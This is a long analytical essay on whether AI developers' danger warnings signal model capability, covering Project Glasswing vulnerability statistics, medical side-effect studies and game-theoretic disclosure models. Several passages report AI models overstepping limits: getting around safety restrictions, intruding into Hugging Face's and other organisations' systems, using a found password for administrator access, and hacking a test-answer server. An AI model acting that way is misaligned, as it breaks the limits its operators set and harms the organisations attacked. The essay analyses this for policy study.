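The security company VulnCheck tracked Project Glasswing from its first weeks because its researcher Patrick Garrity wondered whether the launch had been an overhyped marketing campaign. In November, he harshly criticized the results in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), since Anthropic's ledger listed 37,966 findings but marked only 217 as fixed. Poireault (2026) reported the figure in the trade press in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

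On its own dashboard, however, Anthropic (2026) counted 629 fixes among the 5,087 flaws it had reported to the maintainers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, explains the difference. The 629 are all the reported flaws for which maintainers have released a fix, while the 217 are only those whose status in the ledger is "fixed". The choice of total makes an even bigger difference:

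| | As a share of the 5,087 reported flaws | As a share of all 37,966 findings |
|---|---|---|
| 217 marked as fixed | 4.3% | 0.6% |
| 629 with a fix released | 12.4% | 1.7% |

All four rates describe the same program on the same day, yet the highest is more than twenty times the lowest. None measures the model's ability very well, because maintainers can't fix a flaw before they hear about it, and Anthropic says human review is the bottleneck. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that in October Anthropic had over 29,000 possible flaws but had been able to review only about 6,000 by hand.

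A better test of the April claim is how many findings are real. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. This supports the claim that Anthropic's models can find thousands of real flaws, but it doesn't show how many Mythos had found by April 7, because the total includes later findings and findings by other Claude models.

Garrity doubts the 94.2% figure because the ledger also lists 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings. The duplicates don't refute the figure, since a flaw that was already reported can still be genuine. But KIberblick points out that the firms reviewed only about 17% of all findings, so we can't apply the rate to the rest. Anthropic hired the firms and gave priority to flaws that looked serious.

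Anthropic's severity ratings have fared worse. KIberblick cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. Maintainers may play down flaws in their own code, but they also know better than anyone how people use it. If about half of the 6,009 confirmed flaws deserve those ratings, Anthropic's models would still have found around 3,000 serious flaws, though many fewer than their own ratings imply.

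VulnCheck also questioned the danger itself. It had traced the discovery of 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic, about 0.5% of all those published in 2026, and attackers had exploited only two. But Anthropic was reporting these flaws so that people could fix them, and if that worked, attackers would exploit few of them. Anthropic's warning was about what criminals could do if they had the model, which VulnCheck's count doesn't measure. The count also omits any flaws that companies like Microsoft and Cisco found and quietly fixed in their own products.

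KIberblick notes that VulnCheck sells data about software flaws and advertises its products at the end of the article. KIberblick runs a smaller AI search for flaws and has its own reasons to prefer careful checking to large numbers. VulnCheck's commercial interest doesn't make its figures wrong. A commercial rival or critic may even be the most likely to expose a bluff, since it gains by doing so.

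Much of the work of checking falls on people who didn't issue the warning. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports to maintainers without an outside firm's review, sometimes because the maintainers had asked for them. Of the 34 such reports that curl published, it rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, rated six as low in severity, and had yet to assess nine. If volunteers tire of this work, a developer's claims will become harder to check even though it has published more of them.

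### Developers who grade themselves

Craig Jones, the chief security officer of the security company Ontinue, objects more broadly in DRJ's *Decoding Anthropic’s Era of Fear Marketing* that Anthropic assesses its own models against its own frameworks and then reports the results. Anthropic's policy defines a series of AI safety levels, with stricter controls for more hazardous models, and the company decides which level a model has reached. Jones calls this a closed loop, in which the seller defines the danger and congratulates itself for dealing with it.

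One reply is that outsiders can contradict results once a developer has published them. VulnCheck built much of its case against Glasswing from Anthropic's own ledger. In November, Anthropic lowered three of its published totals after finding that many of the flaws it had reported were duplicates. If the AI Security Institute had found Mythos no better than earlier models, Anthropic would have had to explain why its own claims differed. Critics can try to disprove a specific number, so publishing one makes a false claim more likely to be exposed, even if the developer chose the number.

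Outsiders can show that a test score is wrong, but they can't show in the same way that a score doesn't deserve the label "dangerous", because the label depends on a threshold that the developer set.

Outsiders also can't contradict tests that the developer never mentions. Jones thinks Anthropic selects and frames real risks in ways that suit its business. He doesn't accuse it of lying, and a developer can be selective while reporting only accurate results. Suppose a developer runs 20 tests on a mediocre model, and each has a 5% chance of producing an alarming result by luck. The chance of at least one alarming result is 64%, and the developer can truthfully publish that result and leave out the rest. Outsiders who reran the test would probably discover that the result was a fluke, but they can't rerun it if the developer has withheld the model because of that result.

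## When danger shows power and when it shows a defect

The argument's fifth premise, that danger implies capability, holds for only some dangers. A model that can break into a bank's computers must be good at programming, but one that emails a patient's records to a stranger may be dangerous because it is bad at its task. Even if a developer reports every test honestly, listeners have to work out whether the danger it found shows capability or a defect.

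### Three kinds of finding

The findings behind danger warnings fall roughly into three kinds:

| Finding | Example | Ability it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous ability | When a user asks, the model writes a program that takes over someone else's computer | Whatever the harmful task requires |
| Skilled misbehavior | The model's task is to pass a test, and it breaks into the computer that holds the answers | Planning and technical skill |
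| Malfunction | The model leaks private data or ignores an instruction | Often none |

A model with a dangerous ability may do exactly what its users ask, and the harm then comes from users who make harmful requests. In skilled misbehavior, the model competently pursues a goal nobody wanted or uses methods nobody allowed. A malfunctioning model fails without pursuing any goal, as when it leaks data because it can't tell who should see it, or loses track of an instruction halfway through a long task.

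From the outside, misbehavior and malfunction can look alike. Suppose a model deletes files that its user told it to keep. To tell which it was, the user could revoke the model's permission to delete files and run the task again. If the model had only misread the instruction, it will probably get stuck or carry on without deleting anything. If it was pursuing a goal that required removing the files, it may look for another way to remove them.

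To see how the kind of finding affects listeners' conclusions, take the 100 developers again, 20 of them strong, and suppose that each reports whatever it finds. The rates are illustrative:

| Finding | Strong models that show it | Weak models that show it | Chance that a model that shows it is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can break into a well-defended computer | 60% (12 of 20) | 5% (4 of 80) | 75% |
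| Helps a criminal who pretends to be a researcher | 30% (6 of 20) | 30% (24 of 80) | 20% |
| Leaks private data | 10% (2 of 20) | 30% (24 of 80) | 8% |

All three findings would justify a danger warning, but they affect the estimate differently. The hacking finding has a likelihood ratio of 12 and raises the estimate from 20% to 75%. The finding about the criminal has a ratio of 1 and leaves it at 20%, while the finding about leaks has a ratio of 1/3 and lowers it to about 8%. A developer that warns about leaks has told the public something true and useful, but listeners should then think its model is less likely to be powerful.

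A developer may also find two of these dangers in the same model. If hacking skill and leaks occur independently among strong models, and also among weak ones, listeners can multiply the likelihood ratios to get 12 × 1/3 = 4. The chance that the model is strong is then 50%, down from 75% with the hacking skill alone.

Vague wording makes it unclear which danger the developer found. Suppose a developer announces only that its model "behaved dangerously in testing", and would say so if the model either hacked a computer or leaked data. On the same assumptions, 64% of strong developers and about 34% of weak ones could make this announcement, so it raises the estimated chance that the developer is strong only to 32%. A listener who assumes the model is a skilled hacker will overestimate it.

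### Which dangers grow with capability

Researchers can measure whether a danger is commoner in stronger models. *Safetywashing* (2024) describes a method for finding out whether a safety test is tangled up with general capability. Researchers give a set of models many ordinary tests, of knowledge and reasoning for example, and combine the results into one capability score, based on the dimension along which the models differ most. They then give the same models the safety test and calculate Spearman's correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree. For n models without ties, the formula is:

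correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

Identical rankings give 1 and opposite rankings give −1. Here are five invented models, ranked from 1 (lowest) to 5 (highest):

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General capability | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Success at hacking | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Frequency of data leaks | 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

For hacking, the squared differences add up to 2 and the correlation with capability is 0.9, while for leaks they add up to 38 and the correlation is −0.9. So among these models, hacking is a sign of strength and leaking is a sign of weakness. In *Safetywashing*, a higher score always means a safer model, so both correlations would change sign, and a negative one would mean that models become less safe as they become more capable. *Safetywashing* also compares safety scores with the amount of computing used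 in training, which doesn't depend on which capability tests are chosen.

Epoch AI's findings about Claude Mythos Preview fit the invented pattern, since the model was better at exploiting flaws than earlier models and probably raised fewer false alarms. But this is only one model, and hacking is a favorable case for the fifth premise because it draws on the programming skill that many customers pay for. Other dangers require much less skill. A mediocre image generator can do serious harm by producing fake nude pictures of real people, but this gives customers no evidence about whether its developer can build a good programming assistant.

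A strong correlation across many models may also be of little help in comparing the best ones. In the example of the 100 developers, the ability to break into a well-defended computer is good evidence of strength because few weak models have it. Suppose that a year later 95% of strong models and 80% of weak ones have it. The likelihood ratio falls from 12 to about 1.2, and finding the ability raises the estimated probability that a developer is strong only from 20% to 23%. A warning about it then does little to identify the strong developers, even though the danger may be greater because more people can get such a model.

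Skilled misbehavior is harder to classify as a sign of power or of a defect because it requires both an inclination and the skill to act on it, and these may change in opposite directions as models improve. Suppose that strong models try to get around their restrictions in 2% of tasks and succeed in half of those attempts, while weak models try in 10% of tasks and succeed in 1% of those attempts. Suppose also that an observer starts with a 20% estimate that a model is strong, then watches it do one task. If the observer sees an attempt but not its outcome, the estimate should fall to about 5%, because weak models try five times as often. If the observer sees the attempt succeed, the estimate should instead rise to about 71%, because strong models succeed in 1% of tasks and weak ones in 0.1%.

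A developer that reports how far its model got therefore gives better evidence of power than one that reports only that the model tried. Anthropic's statement to investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques suggests their skill is growing, but it doesn't show whether they try more often.

Malfunctions are hard to interpret for a different reason, which is that the public hears about the number of errors but seldom the rate. Suppose a weak model makes a serious error in one conversation in 1,000 and has a million conversations a day, while a strong model makes one in 10,000 but has 100 million. The strong model has a tenth of the error rate, yet it makes 10,000 serious errors a day and the weak model makes 1,000. Someone who judged the two by the number of news stories about their errors would conclude that the weak model was more reliable.

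### Side effects as a sign that a drug works

Researchers could directly test how people interpret such findings by telling some people that a model had hacked a company and others that it had leaked data, then asking both groups how capable they think it is. Medical researchers have done comparable studies of side effects, which are unpleasant but may also lead patients to believe that a drug is strong.

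In *How side effects can improve treatment efficacy* (2024), Schenk, Fadai and Büchel led 77 healthy volunteers to expect nasal sprays of fentanyl, a powerful painkiller, before exposing them to painful heat. No spray contained fentanyl. Some contained capsaicin, the substance that makes chili peppers hot, which caused mild burning, and the others contained salt water. The volunteers felt less pain after the sprays that burned. Distraction by the burning may explain part of this, but not all of it, because the effect depended on how each person believed side effects relate to a treatment's success and on which treatment they thought they were getting.

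The side effect in this experiment was a false signal that convinced people a spray with no painkiller in it was working. A warning from a weak developer might similarly convince customers that a mediocre model is powerful.

*A test of positive suggestions about side effects* (Fernandez, Kirsch and colleagues, 2019) used real drugs and got a more complicated result. The researchers gave 66 healthy men a standard painkiller together with atropine. They told the men that atropine was a second painkiller, but had chosen it because it causes a dry mouth. In a video, a doctor told half of the men that a side effect might be "a signal that the drug is working". The other half heard that they should report any side effects so that the staff could make them comfortable.

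On a 10-point scale, pain fell by an average of 1.05 points among the men who heard the positive message and 1.03 among the others, so the message made no difference overall. But men with more side effects reported more relief only if they had heard the message. Perhaps men who had learned to welcome side effects were disappointed if they felt few, which would cancel out the benefit to the rest.

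The men also knew that they were getting active drugs, so side effects gave them less new information. Fernandez and colleagues describe an earlier trial that used the same method with atropine, in which participants knew they might receive a placebo. Side effects changed people's beliefs about which treatment they had received, and those beliefs increased their response to the painkiller. If AI audiences are similar, a danger warning should impress people most when they are unsure whether a model is any good, and have little effect on those who already use it every day.

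Timing also matters. *Causal Inference in Studies with Functional Unmasking*, a paper on the design of drug trials, distinguishes when patients first notice side effects from when they first notice benefits. Noticing a benefit raises their expectations. For example, someone whose headache is fading after an aspirin concludes that the pill was real and expects to feel better still. Until patients notice a benefit, side effects may be their only clue that they took a real drug. People who hear a warning about an unreleased model are in a similar position, since they have heard about its dangers but cannot yet try it.

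Patients may be right to welcome side effects if the same process causes both the harm and the benefit. Cancer drugs called immune checkpoint inhibitors free the immune system to attack a tumor, but it may also attack healthy tissue. *Learning About and Living With Toxicity*, a 2024 interview study, quotes a patient who was pleased to get a rash and hoped every day for more side effects like it. A doctor told another patient that if the drug stirred up the immune system enough to cause problems, "it's probably annoying your melanoma just as much."

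The capsaicin had no such connection to pain relief, except in the volunteers' minds. Hacking skill resembles the immune reaction, because a model that understands programs well enough to write them can also use that understanding to attack them. A data leak is more like the burning spray, because it's unpleasant and has nothing to do with how well the product works.

### One incident, two readings

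What people are told about a symptom can also change how they interpret it. *Changing patient mindsets about non–life-threatening symptoms during oral immunotherapy* (Howe, Leibowitz and colleagues, 2019) reports a study of 50 children and teenagers who took peanut doses for six months to reduce an allergy. Some families were told that mild allergic symptoms were side effects of the treatment, and others were told that the symptoms could be a sign it was working. Both groups received the same safety information.

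Howe reports in Physician's Weekly that the families who saw symptoms as a good sign worried less about them, and that the children were less likely to skip or reduce doses. Stanford Medicine's *positive mindset about side effects of peanut allergy treatment* (2019) reports that these children also had fewer symptoms late in the treatment, as the doses rose (1.2% compared with 3.5%). Howe would like larger studies to confirm the results, because a single provider in one clinic delivered the program.

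AI companies and journalists make similar choices when they describe an incident. By September 2026, the public had learned of several cases in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organizations' computer systems without permission. *Three More AI Hacking Incidents, and a Push to 'Pace the Frontier'*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends two accounts of the case in which an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Time* magazine's headline was "How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model". Hugging Face called its own technical account "Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion". *Time*'s headline draws attention to OpenAI's failure, while Hugging Face's title could suggest a skilled intruder.

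TechCrunch's editors disagreed in much the same way that month, according to iFeng. Kirsten Korosec thought that companies that keep disclosing how their models break through restrictions may be showing off without meaning to, because nobody would worry about losing control of a weak model. Sean O'Kane had the impression from the recent incidents that some companies do not yet fully control what their models do, and he didn't think the incidents looked like carefully packaged publicity.

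Korosec's conclusion was about the models and O'Kane's was about the companies, so both could be right. A dangerous incident can show both that a model is powerful and that the company behind it can't control it.

But the two readings compete to some extent, because getting past poor safeguards is only weak evidence that a model is powerful. Suppose a listener thinks a model has a 20% chance of being strong, and knows that strong models get past good safeguards in 30% of tests and weak models in 1%. On hearing that the model got past them, the listener should raise that chance to 88%. If the safeguards are so poor that 90% of strong models and 60% of weak ones get past them, the same news should raise it only to 27%. The more O'Kane blames a company's carelessness, the less Korosec can infer about its model's power.

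In one incident Anthropic disclosed to investors, the model got administrator access with a password it had found. Anthropic could truthfully say that its model had broken into a real system, or that somebody had left a password where the model could find it. A company that wants to look strong has a reason to prefer the first description, and one worried about lawsuits may want to avoid both. To judge the model, listeners need to know what security it had to get past, and a short announcement is unlikely to include that.

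Anthony Ha, the third editor, was most worried that the big AI companies seem less and less sure they can predict and control their models. Growing power could explain this, since a more capable model can do more things its developer hasn't thought of. Hurried engineering could explain it just as well. Ha also pointed out that Evan Hubinger's figure for the risk of extinction, over 10%, looked like a subjective estimate with no calculation that others could check, so it can't help decide between these explanations.

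### Why a buyer may believe the warning and not buy

Serazio argues that the industry's bets will pay off only if people adopt AI throughout their lives, and that they will do so only if it is good enough. He means "'kill us all' good enough," not good enough to avoid hallucinating, or making things up. Yet plenty of buyers would settle for a model that doesn't make things up, and the industry's own advertising appeals to more modest wishes than Serazio's phrase suggests. He studied more than seventy recent television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and empowerment for entrepreneurs. Other examples he gives show AI organizing a book club and writing a child's fan letter.

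Side effects can lead patients to stop taking drugs that work. Fernandez and colleagues cite a study of pregabalin, a treatment for nerve pain, in which 66% of patients had at least one side effect and 18% stopped taking the drug because of side effects. The cancer patients who took side effects as a hopeful sign sometimes had to stop treatment when those effects became too severe. Many were disappointed, so they evidently didn't think the drug was weak.

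A business can reach the same decision by arithmetic. An earlier example treated power and control as features that customers weigh differently, and differences in what an accident would cost them can explain why they do. For each task that a business hands to a model:

expected gain = saving − chance of an accident × cost of an accident

Suppose a powerful model saves $50 per task but causes an accident once in 10,000 tasks. A weaker and steadier model saves only $20 but causes an accident once in 100,000 tasks. The expected gain per task is then:

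| Cost of an accident | Powerful model | Steadier model |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | +$40 | +$19 |
| $1 million | −$50 | +$10 |
| $3 million | −$250 | −$10 |

The powerful model is the better choice if an accident costs less than about $333,000. Above that, the steadier model is better, and above $2 million the business should use neither. A buyer for whom an accident would cost $1 million can accept everything the developer says about its model's power and still choose the steadier one. Even if a new danger warning persuaded this buyer that the powerful model would save $80 per task instead of $50, the buyer would still expect to lose an average of $20 per task by using it.

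A dangerous ability need not raise a buyer's accident rate much, because the model uses it only when somebody asks. A law firm whose employees don't want to hack anyone can probably accept a model that could. Skilled misbehavior and malfunctions happen without anyone asking, so they harm the firm directly. Of the three, a dangerous ability is therefore the most attractive for a developer to warn about, since it is usually the best evidence of power and gives ordinary customers the least reason to stay away.

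Safety problems can be expensive for the developer. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* mentions legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployment and a loss of trust among corporate customers. In the most pessimistic scenario from the financial news service ION Analytics, corporate clients find AI hugely useful for several tasks but consider autonomous agents too unreliable for critical customer-facing work. Their finance chiefs then cut spending on AI and switch to cheaper models, and Anthropic's growth slows. These clients could still believe that Anthropic's models were powerful.

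Investors have less reason than customers to worry about a dangerous model. In the week after Coxon's resignation made news, Peck (2026) reported in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* that the possibility of an AI apocalypse was turning out to be "surprisingly bullish", meaning good for share prices. Shareholders get part of the profit if a powerful model succeeds. If it does serious harm to a customer's computers, they can lose no more than the price of their shares, while the customer's losses have no such limit. But the profit has to come from customers, so Morningstar advises investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow Anthropic's releases or restrict how it makes money from its most capable models. An investor who buys the shares because the models sound dangerous is betting that this won't put customers off.

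## What a competitor infers from a verified warning

Rival developers who read a danger warning may conclude that they are falling behind. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), a paper on testing models for dangerous abilities, pointed out that the results of such tests often correlate with a model's overall capability. Competitors who saw the results might decide to sacrifice safety to catch up.

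A developer wants investors to think its model is powerful, but it may not want competitors to think so. If it knows competitors are listening, it may word a warning differently or say nothing.

### How a second listener changes a message

*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) analyzes how a second listener affects claims that nobody can check. One example is a firm whose statements reach both investors and a rival considering entering its market. The paper compares what a speaker can credibly tell each listener in private with what it can credibly tell both in public.

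Suppose a developer knows whether it is strong or weak, and talks to investors, to a rival, or to defenders, meaning the people who protect software from attack. The table gives invented figures for how much the developer gains by telling the truth instead of getting away with a lie:

| Who is listening | Strong developer | Weak developer | Is the claim credible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | +5 | −3 | No |
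| Rival | −4 | +4 | No |
| Investors and rival | +1 | +1 | Yes |
| Defenders | +2 | +2 | Yes |
| Defenders and rival | −2 | +6 | No |

A claim is credible only if neither a weak nor a strong developer would gain by lying. A weak developer speaking privately to investors would claim to be strong, while a strong developer speaking privately to its rival would claim to be weak so that the rival didn't hurry. A public claim reaches both audiences, and the loss from one outweighs the gain from the other, which removes the reason to lie. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. For example, if a weak developer would gain 3 from investors by claiming to be strong but lose 4 by provoking the rival, it tells the truth.

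A second listener can also prevent honest communication, an effect they call subversion. In the table, a strong developer would tell defenders the truth in private, but not if the rival can hear.

Mutual discipline requires the developer's stakes with investors and with its rival to be fairly even. If investors mattered twice as much, a weak developer would gain 6 by deceiving them and lose only 4 to the rival, so it would lie in public too. A company about to sell shares could easily be in that position.

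A warning may provoke rivals, and that risk gives listeners a reason to believe some warnings they could otherwise dismiss. But a boast reaches the same rivals and may provoke them just as much, so the risk doesn't make a warning more credible than a boast.

*Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* (Battaglini and Makarov, 2010) tested the theory on 48 students at Princeton. One student saw whether the state of the game was "heads" or "tails" and sent a message to one or two others, who then chose an action. Senders behaved as the theory predicts in all ten comparisons between private and public messages, and receivers did so in eight. Receivers tended to focus on their own relationship with the sender and partly ignore the other receiver, though they improved with practice. Investors reading a danger warning might similarly forget that the developer's rivals are reading it.

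### A warning that comes with proof

Ding studied what happens if a developer can prove the danger, so that it cannot lie about it but can still keep quiet. The model has two developers, a sender and a rival, and events happen in this order:

1. The sender learns whether its research is advanced, whether its tests have produced proof of a dangerous ability, and how much it would cost to publish that proof.
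2. If it has proof, it either publishes a warning or stays silent.
3. If it warns, defenders fix the weakness that the warning describes.
4. The rival, which sees only whether there was a warning, either keeps to its planned pace or accelerates, for example by starting a training run early.

An advanced sender has reached a technical milestone, but its rival still has a chance to catch up. The warning contains nothing else about how good the sender's model is, so the rival has to infer this from the fact that the sender found a danger and chose to publish it.

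In Ding's numerical example, accelerating costs the rival 3. It earns the rival 10 if the sender is advanced, because there is then a valuable market to fight over, and nothing otherwise. Once the rival knows that the danger is real, accelerating costs it another 3, since it would also suffer in an accident. After a warning, it therefore pays to accelerate only if the chance that the sender is advanced is at least u:

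u = (cost of accelerating + extra risk − gain if the sender isn't advanced) / (gain if it is − gain if it isn't)

u = (3 + 3 − 0) / (10 − 0) = 60%

The example also assumes that 20% of developers find proof of danger. Of those, 70% are advanced, compared with 10% of the rest. Before any news, the chance that the sender is advanced is:

0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 22%

That is too low for the rival to accelerate. But if someone picked a proven danger at random and published it, the chance would rise to 70%. The rival would then accelerate, because it would expect to gain 7 and give up 6.

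### Why advanced developers keep quiet

A developer chooses whether to warn, so its warning isn't a random finding. In the example, a sender with proof gets a benefit, b, of 4 from publishing it, partly because defenders then make an accident less likely. The cost of publishing is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 12. If the rival accelerates, an advanced sender loses 3 and any other sender loses only 1, since it has less of a lead to protect. A sender warns if:

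cost of publishing < b − (loss if the rival accelerates × chance that it accelerates)

If the rival never accelerated, a third of senders with proof would publish it, whether or not they were advanced. A sender that warned would then have a 70% chance of being advanced, so the rival would want to accelerate. If the rival always accelerated, only 8% of advanced senders with proof would warn, compared with 25% of other senders with proof. A sender that warned would then have a 44% chance of being advanced, so the rival would do better to keep to its plan.

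The stable outcome is in between. The rival accelerates after 61% of warnings, and 18% of advanced senders with proof publish it, compared with 28% of the others. The chance that a sender that warns is advanced is then:

(0.7 × 0.182) / (0.7 × 0.182 + 0.3 × 0.283) = 60%

This is exactly the rival's threshold, so it has no reason to prefer either response. The general formula for the chance of pursuit, when it lies between 0 and 1, is:

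chance of pursuit = b / M

M = K + (1 − q) × u × (K − k) / (q − u)

Here q, the chance after a random finding, is 70%, an advanced sender's loss K is 3, and another sender's loss k is 1. M comes to 6.6, and 4 / 6.6 is 61%. The rival always accelerates if b is at least M and never accelerates if q is at most u.

The result doesn't require companies to set their research schedules at random. Ding also considers rivals whose costs of accelerating differ. Each rival then has a definite response to a warning, but the sender doesn't know which kind it faces. The chance that a warning comes from an advanced developer no longer has to equal a single threshold, but advanced developers still withhold more.

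### What the rival still learns

Selective withholding means choosing which true findings to publish, so that the published ones are not a fair sample. It makes a warning weaker evidence of progress, but far from useless. Here is what the example implies for 10,000 developers:

| | Advanced | Others | Share that are advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| All developers | 2,200 | 7,800 | 22% |
| Those with proof of danger | 1,400 | 600 | 70% |
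| Those that warn | 255 | 170 | 60% |

About 64% of advanced developers have proof of danger, compared with 8% of the others, which gives a likelihood ratio of 8.3. Among developers with proof, advanced ones are only 0.64 times as likely as the others to publish it. Multiplying these two ratios gives a likelihood ratio of 5.3 for the warning.

The original worked example assumed that strong developers issue warnings more often than weak ones. They also do in Ding's example, but only because so few weak developers have anything to warn about. Among developers with the same evidence, the strong ones are more reluctant to publish it.

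Silence is less revealing here than in the original example. The rival's estimate that a silent developer is advanced falls from 22% to about 20%, because most silent developers have no proof of danger and some advanced ones are hiding theirs.

Companies that publish earnings forecasts seem to select themselves in the opposite direction. *Signaling Long-Term Information Using Short-Term Forecasts* (Zhou, 2025) summarizes research showing that managers are more willing to issue a short-term forecast if they expect the company to do well in the long term. Issuing one leads investors to expect another, which a company with poor prospects would rather avoid. Publishing a forecast helped predict a company's performance for up to three years.

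A danger warning may create a similar expectation, because people who have read alarming test results for one model will ask about the next. This would encourage developers to start publishing if they expect their models to keep improving, but fear of rivals discourages those with a lead to protect, and either effect could be stronger. In Zhou's data, publishing a forecast was a weaker sign of a company's prospects when new competitors were more likely to enter its industry, which fits the idea that rivals make strong companies more cautious.

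Proof of danger can also frighten a rival out of accelerating. If the extra risk in the example lowered the rival's payoff by 5 instead of 3, the rival would need to be 80% sure that the sender was advanced before accelerating, so a 70% chance wouldn't be enough. Advanced developers would then have no special reason to keep quiet, and a warning would be as informative as a random finding.

### Paying developers to warn

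A government that wants more warnings could pay for them or offer legal protection to developers that issue them. In the model, either reward increases b, the sender's benefit from publishing. To estimate the effect on safety, Ding assumes that the defenders' response to a warning cuts the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, while an accelerating rival adds 4. A warning therefore makes an accident less likely as long as the chance of pursuit is below 75%. The table shows what happens as the benefit increases:

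| Benefit from warning | Developers that warn | Chance that a developer that warns is advanced | Chance that the rival accelerates | Change in accident risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (no outside reward) | 0.8% | 60% | 11% | −0.020 |
| 2.475 | 2.6% | 60% | 38% | −0.039 |
| 4 | 4.2% | 60% | 61% | −0.024 |
| 7 | 7.7% | 61% | 100% | +0.077 |

A moderate reward for warning makes everyone safer, but a large one makes an accident more likely than if nobody could warn. The chance that a developer that warns is advanced hardly changes with the size of the reward. A larger reward attracts advanced developers that would have kept quiet, which would normally raise the rival's estimate of that chance above 60%. But the rival then accelerates more often, which deters some of these developers from warning. An official who checked only the accuracy of the warnings and the type of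 developer issuing them would not notice that the race had sped up.

Ding counts publicity as an outside reward. A developer that gains nothing from a warning except a lower risk of accident will publish only if the defenders' work reduces that risk more than provoking its rival raises it. If the warning also attracts customers or investors, the developer might publish even when doing so makes an accident more likely. So if Sam Altman was right to accuse Anthropic of fear-based marketing, that would be a reason to worry about the effects of Anthropic's warnings even if they were entirely true.

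The claim that unrewarded warnings reduce risk is also weak because it assumes an accident would harm the developer in the same way as everyone else. A developer might publish a warning that protects its own users even though the race it sets off endangers people whose losses the developer doesn't bear.

### Warning in private

Developers could also report dangers confidentially to defenders, so that rivals never hear of them. Ding adds this option to the example in which publishing brings a benefit of 4. A confidential report reaches fewer defenders, so it cuts the risk of an accident by 2 percentage points instead of 3, and the developer's benefit is 3.75.

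When a developer can either warn publicly or report confidentially, the chance that a public warning leads the rival to accelerate falls from 61% to 8%. An advanced developer gives up only 0.25 by reporting confidentially and loses 3 if the rival accelerates, so it will warn publicly only if the chance of acceleration is at most 0.25 / 3, or about 8%. If the chance were higher, every advanced developer would report confidentially. Public warnings would then come only from developers that weren't advanced, and the rival would have no reason to accelerate.

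About a third of the advanced developers that report now do so confidentially. More developers of both kinds report their findings, and accident risk falls by more than six times as much as before. A developer that warns in public still has a 60% chance of being advanced.

If publication were compulsory, by contrast, the rival would know that every proven danger had become public, so its estimate after a warning would be 70% and it would always accelerate. With the example's figures, this would raise the chance of an accident by 0.2 percentage points. Ding suggests instead requiring developers to give confidential records of their tests to an oversight body, which could compare them with the public warnings to see what was missing.

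### When nobody warns

If the benefit from warning is small, the model has a second stable outcome, in which every developer stays silent. Suppose everyone believes that only an advanced developer would ever warn. The rival would then respond to any warning by accelerating. Even a less advanced developer loses 1 from that pursuit, so no developer gains by warning if the benefit is 1 or less. Since nobody warns, the belief is never tested. In the example, the benefit without an outside reward is 0.75, so silence is possible.

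Ding argues that the belief behind this silence isn't very reasonable. With a benefit of 0.75 and almost no cost of publishing, an advanced developer would gain by warning only if the chance of pursuit were below 25%, while any other developer would gain if it were below 75%. A developer that isn't advanced is therefore more likely to be the first to warn, and a rival that understood this wouldn't accelerate. But game theorists disagree about how much of this reasoning to expect from players, and a weaker standard test of reasonable beliefs doesn't rule out the silence.

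### When the rival can't catch up

If the sender's lead is too large for the rival to overtake, news of the sender's progress would instead discourage the rival, and advanced developers would have more reason than others to publish. Suppose 30% of advanced developers with proof warned, compared with 20% of other developers with proof. A developer that warned would then have a 78% chance of being advanced, higher than after a random finding, so selective withholding would make a warning stronger evidence of power.

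Kocourek's *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* finds that a firm gains by announcing a breakthrough only if its rival hasn't already announced one and the research is expensive. Training a leading AI model is expensive, but rivals may not give up easily when so much money is at stake. A developer's decision to warn is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the developer thinks its rivals can still catch up.

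In other theories, better information about rivals slows the race down. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes a race in which each advance increases the risk of a disaster that would end every firm's profits. If firms can watch each other closely, a firm considering stopping knows that its rival will see it stop and may stop too. When firms learn about each other more slowly, they push the technology further. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates that three racing developers would get through the "takeoff" to much more powerful AI in 18 months, and that a common limit on research would stretch this to 69 months. Developers would slow to the same pace without a limit if they all immediately published everything they learned about improving their models, because none of them could get ahead.

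These results don't contradict Ding's. A single voluntary warning gives the rival a glimpse of the sender's progress, but it doesn't let the two monitor each other continuously or give the rival the sender's methods. The rival learns that it may be behind, and it can respond only by accelerating.

### Rivals who doubt the danger

In Ding's model, the rival never doubts that the danger is real, but an actual competitor might suspect that a warning is a trick to slow it down. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, starts from that suspicion. In its model, two developers each have a private system for detecting danger, and each decides whether to begin a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

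Because each developer fears losing its place in the race, both may demand so much evidence before acting that even a compelling warning doesn't lead them to act together. And if a developer publishes only the findings that make a danger look severe, its rival may stop trusting the evidence it shares.

Suppose a rival thinks there is a 30% chance that a danger is serious. An honest developer warns only if the danger is serious, but a manipulative one can always find some alarming result to publish. A warning then raises the rival's estimate to only 46% if half of developers are manipulative, but to 90% if 5% are.

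Selective disclosure therefore weakens a different belief in each model. In Ding's model, advanced developers hide true findings, so the rival believes in the danger but is less impressed by the sender's progress. In the ICML model, a developer picks the most frightening findings, so the rival doubts the danger itself. That doubt gives the rival less reason to be careful, and perhaps less reason to be impressed.

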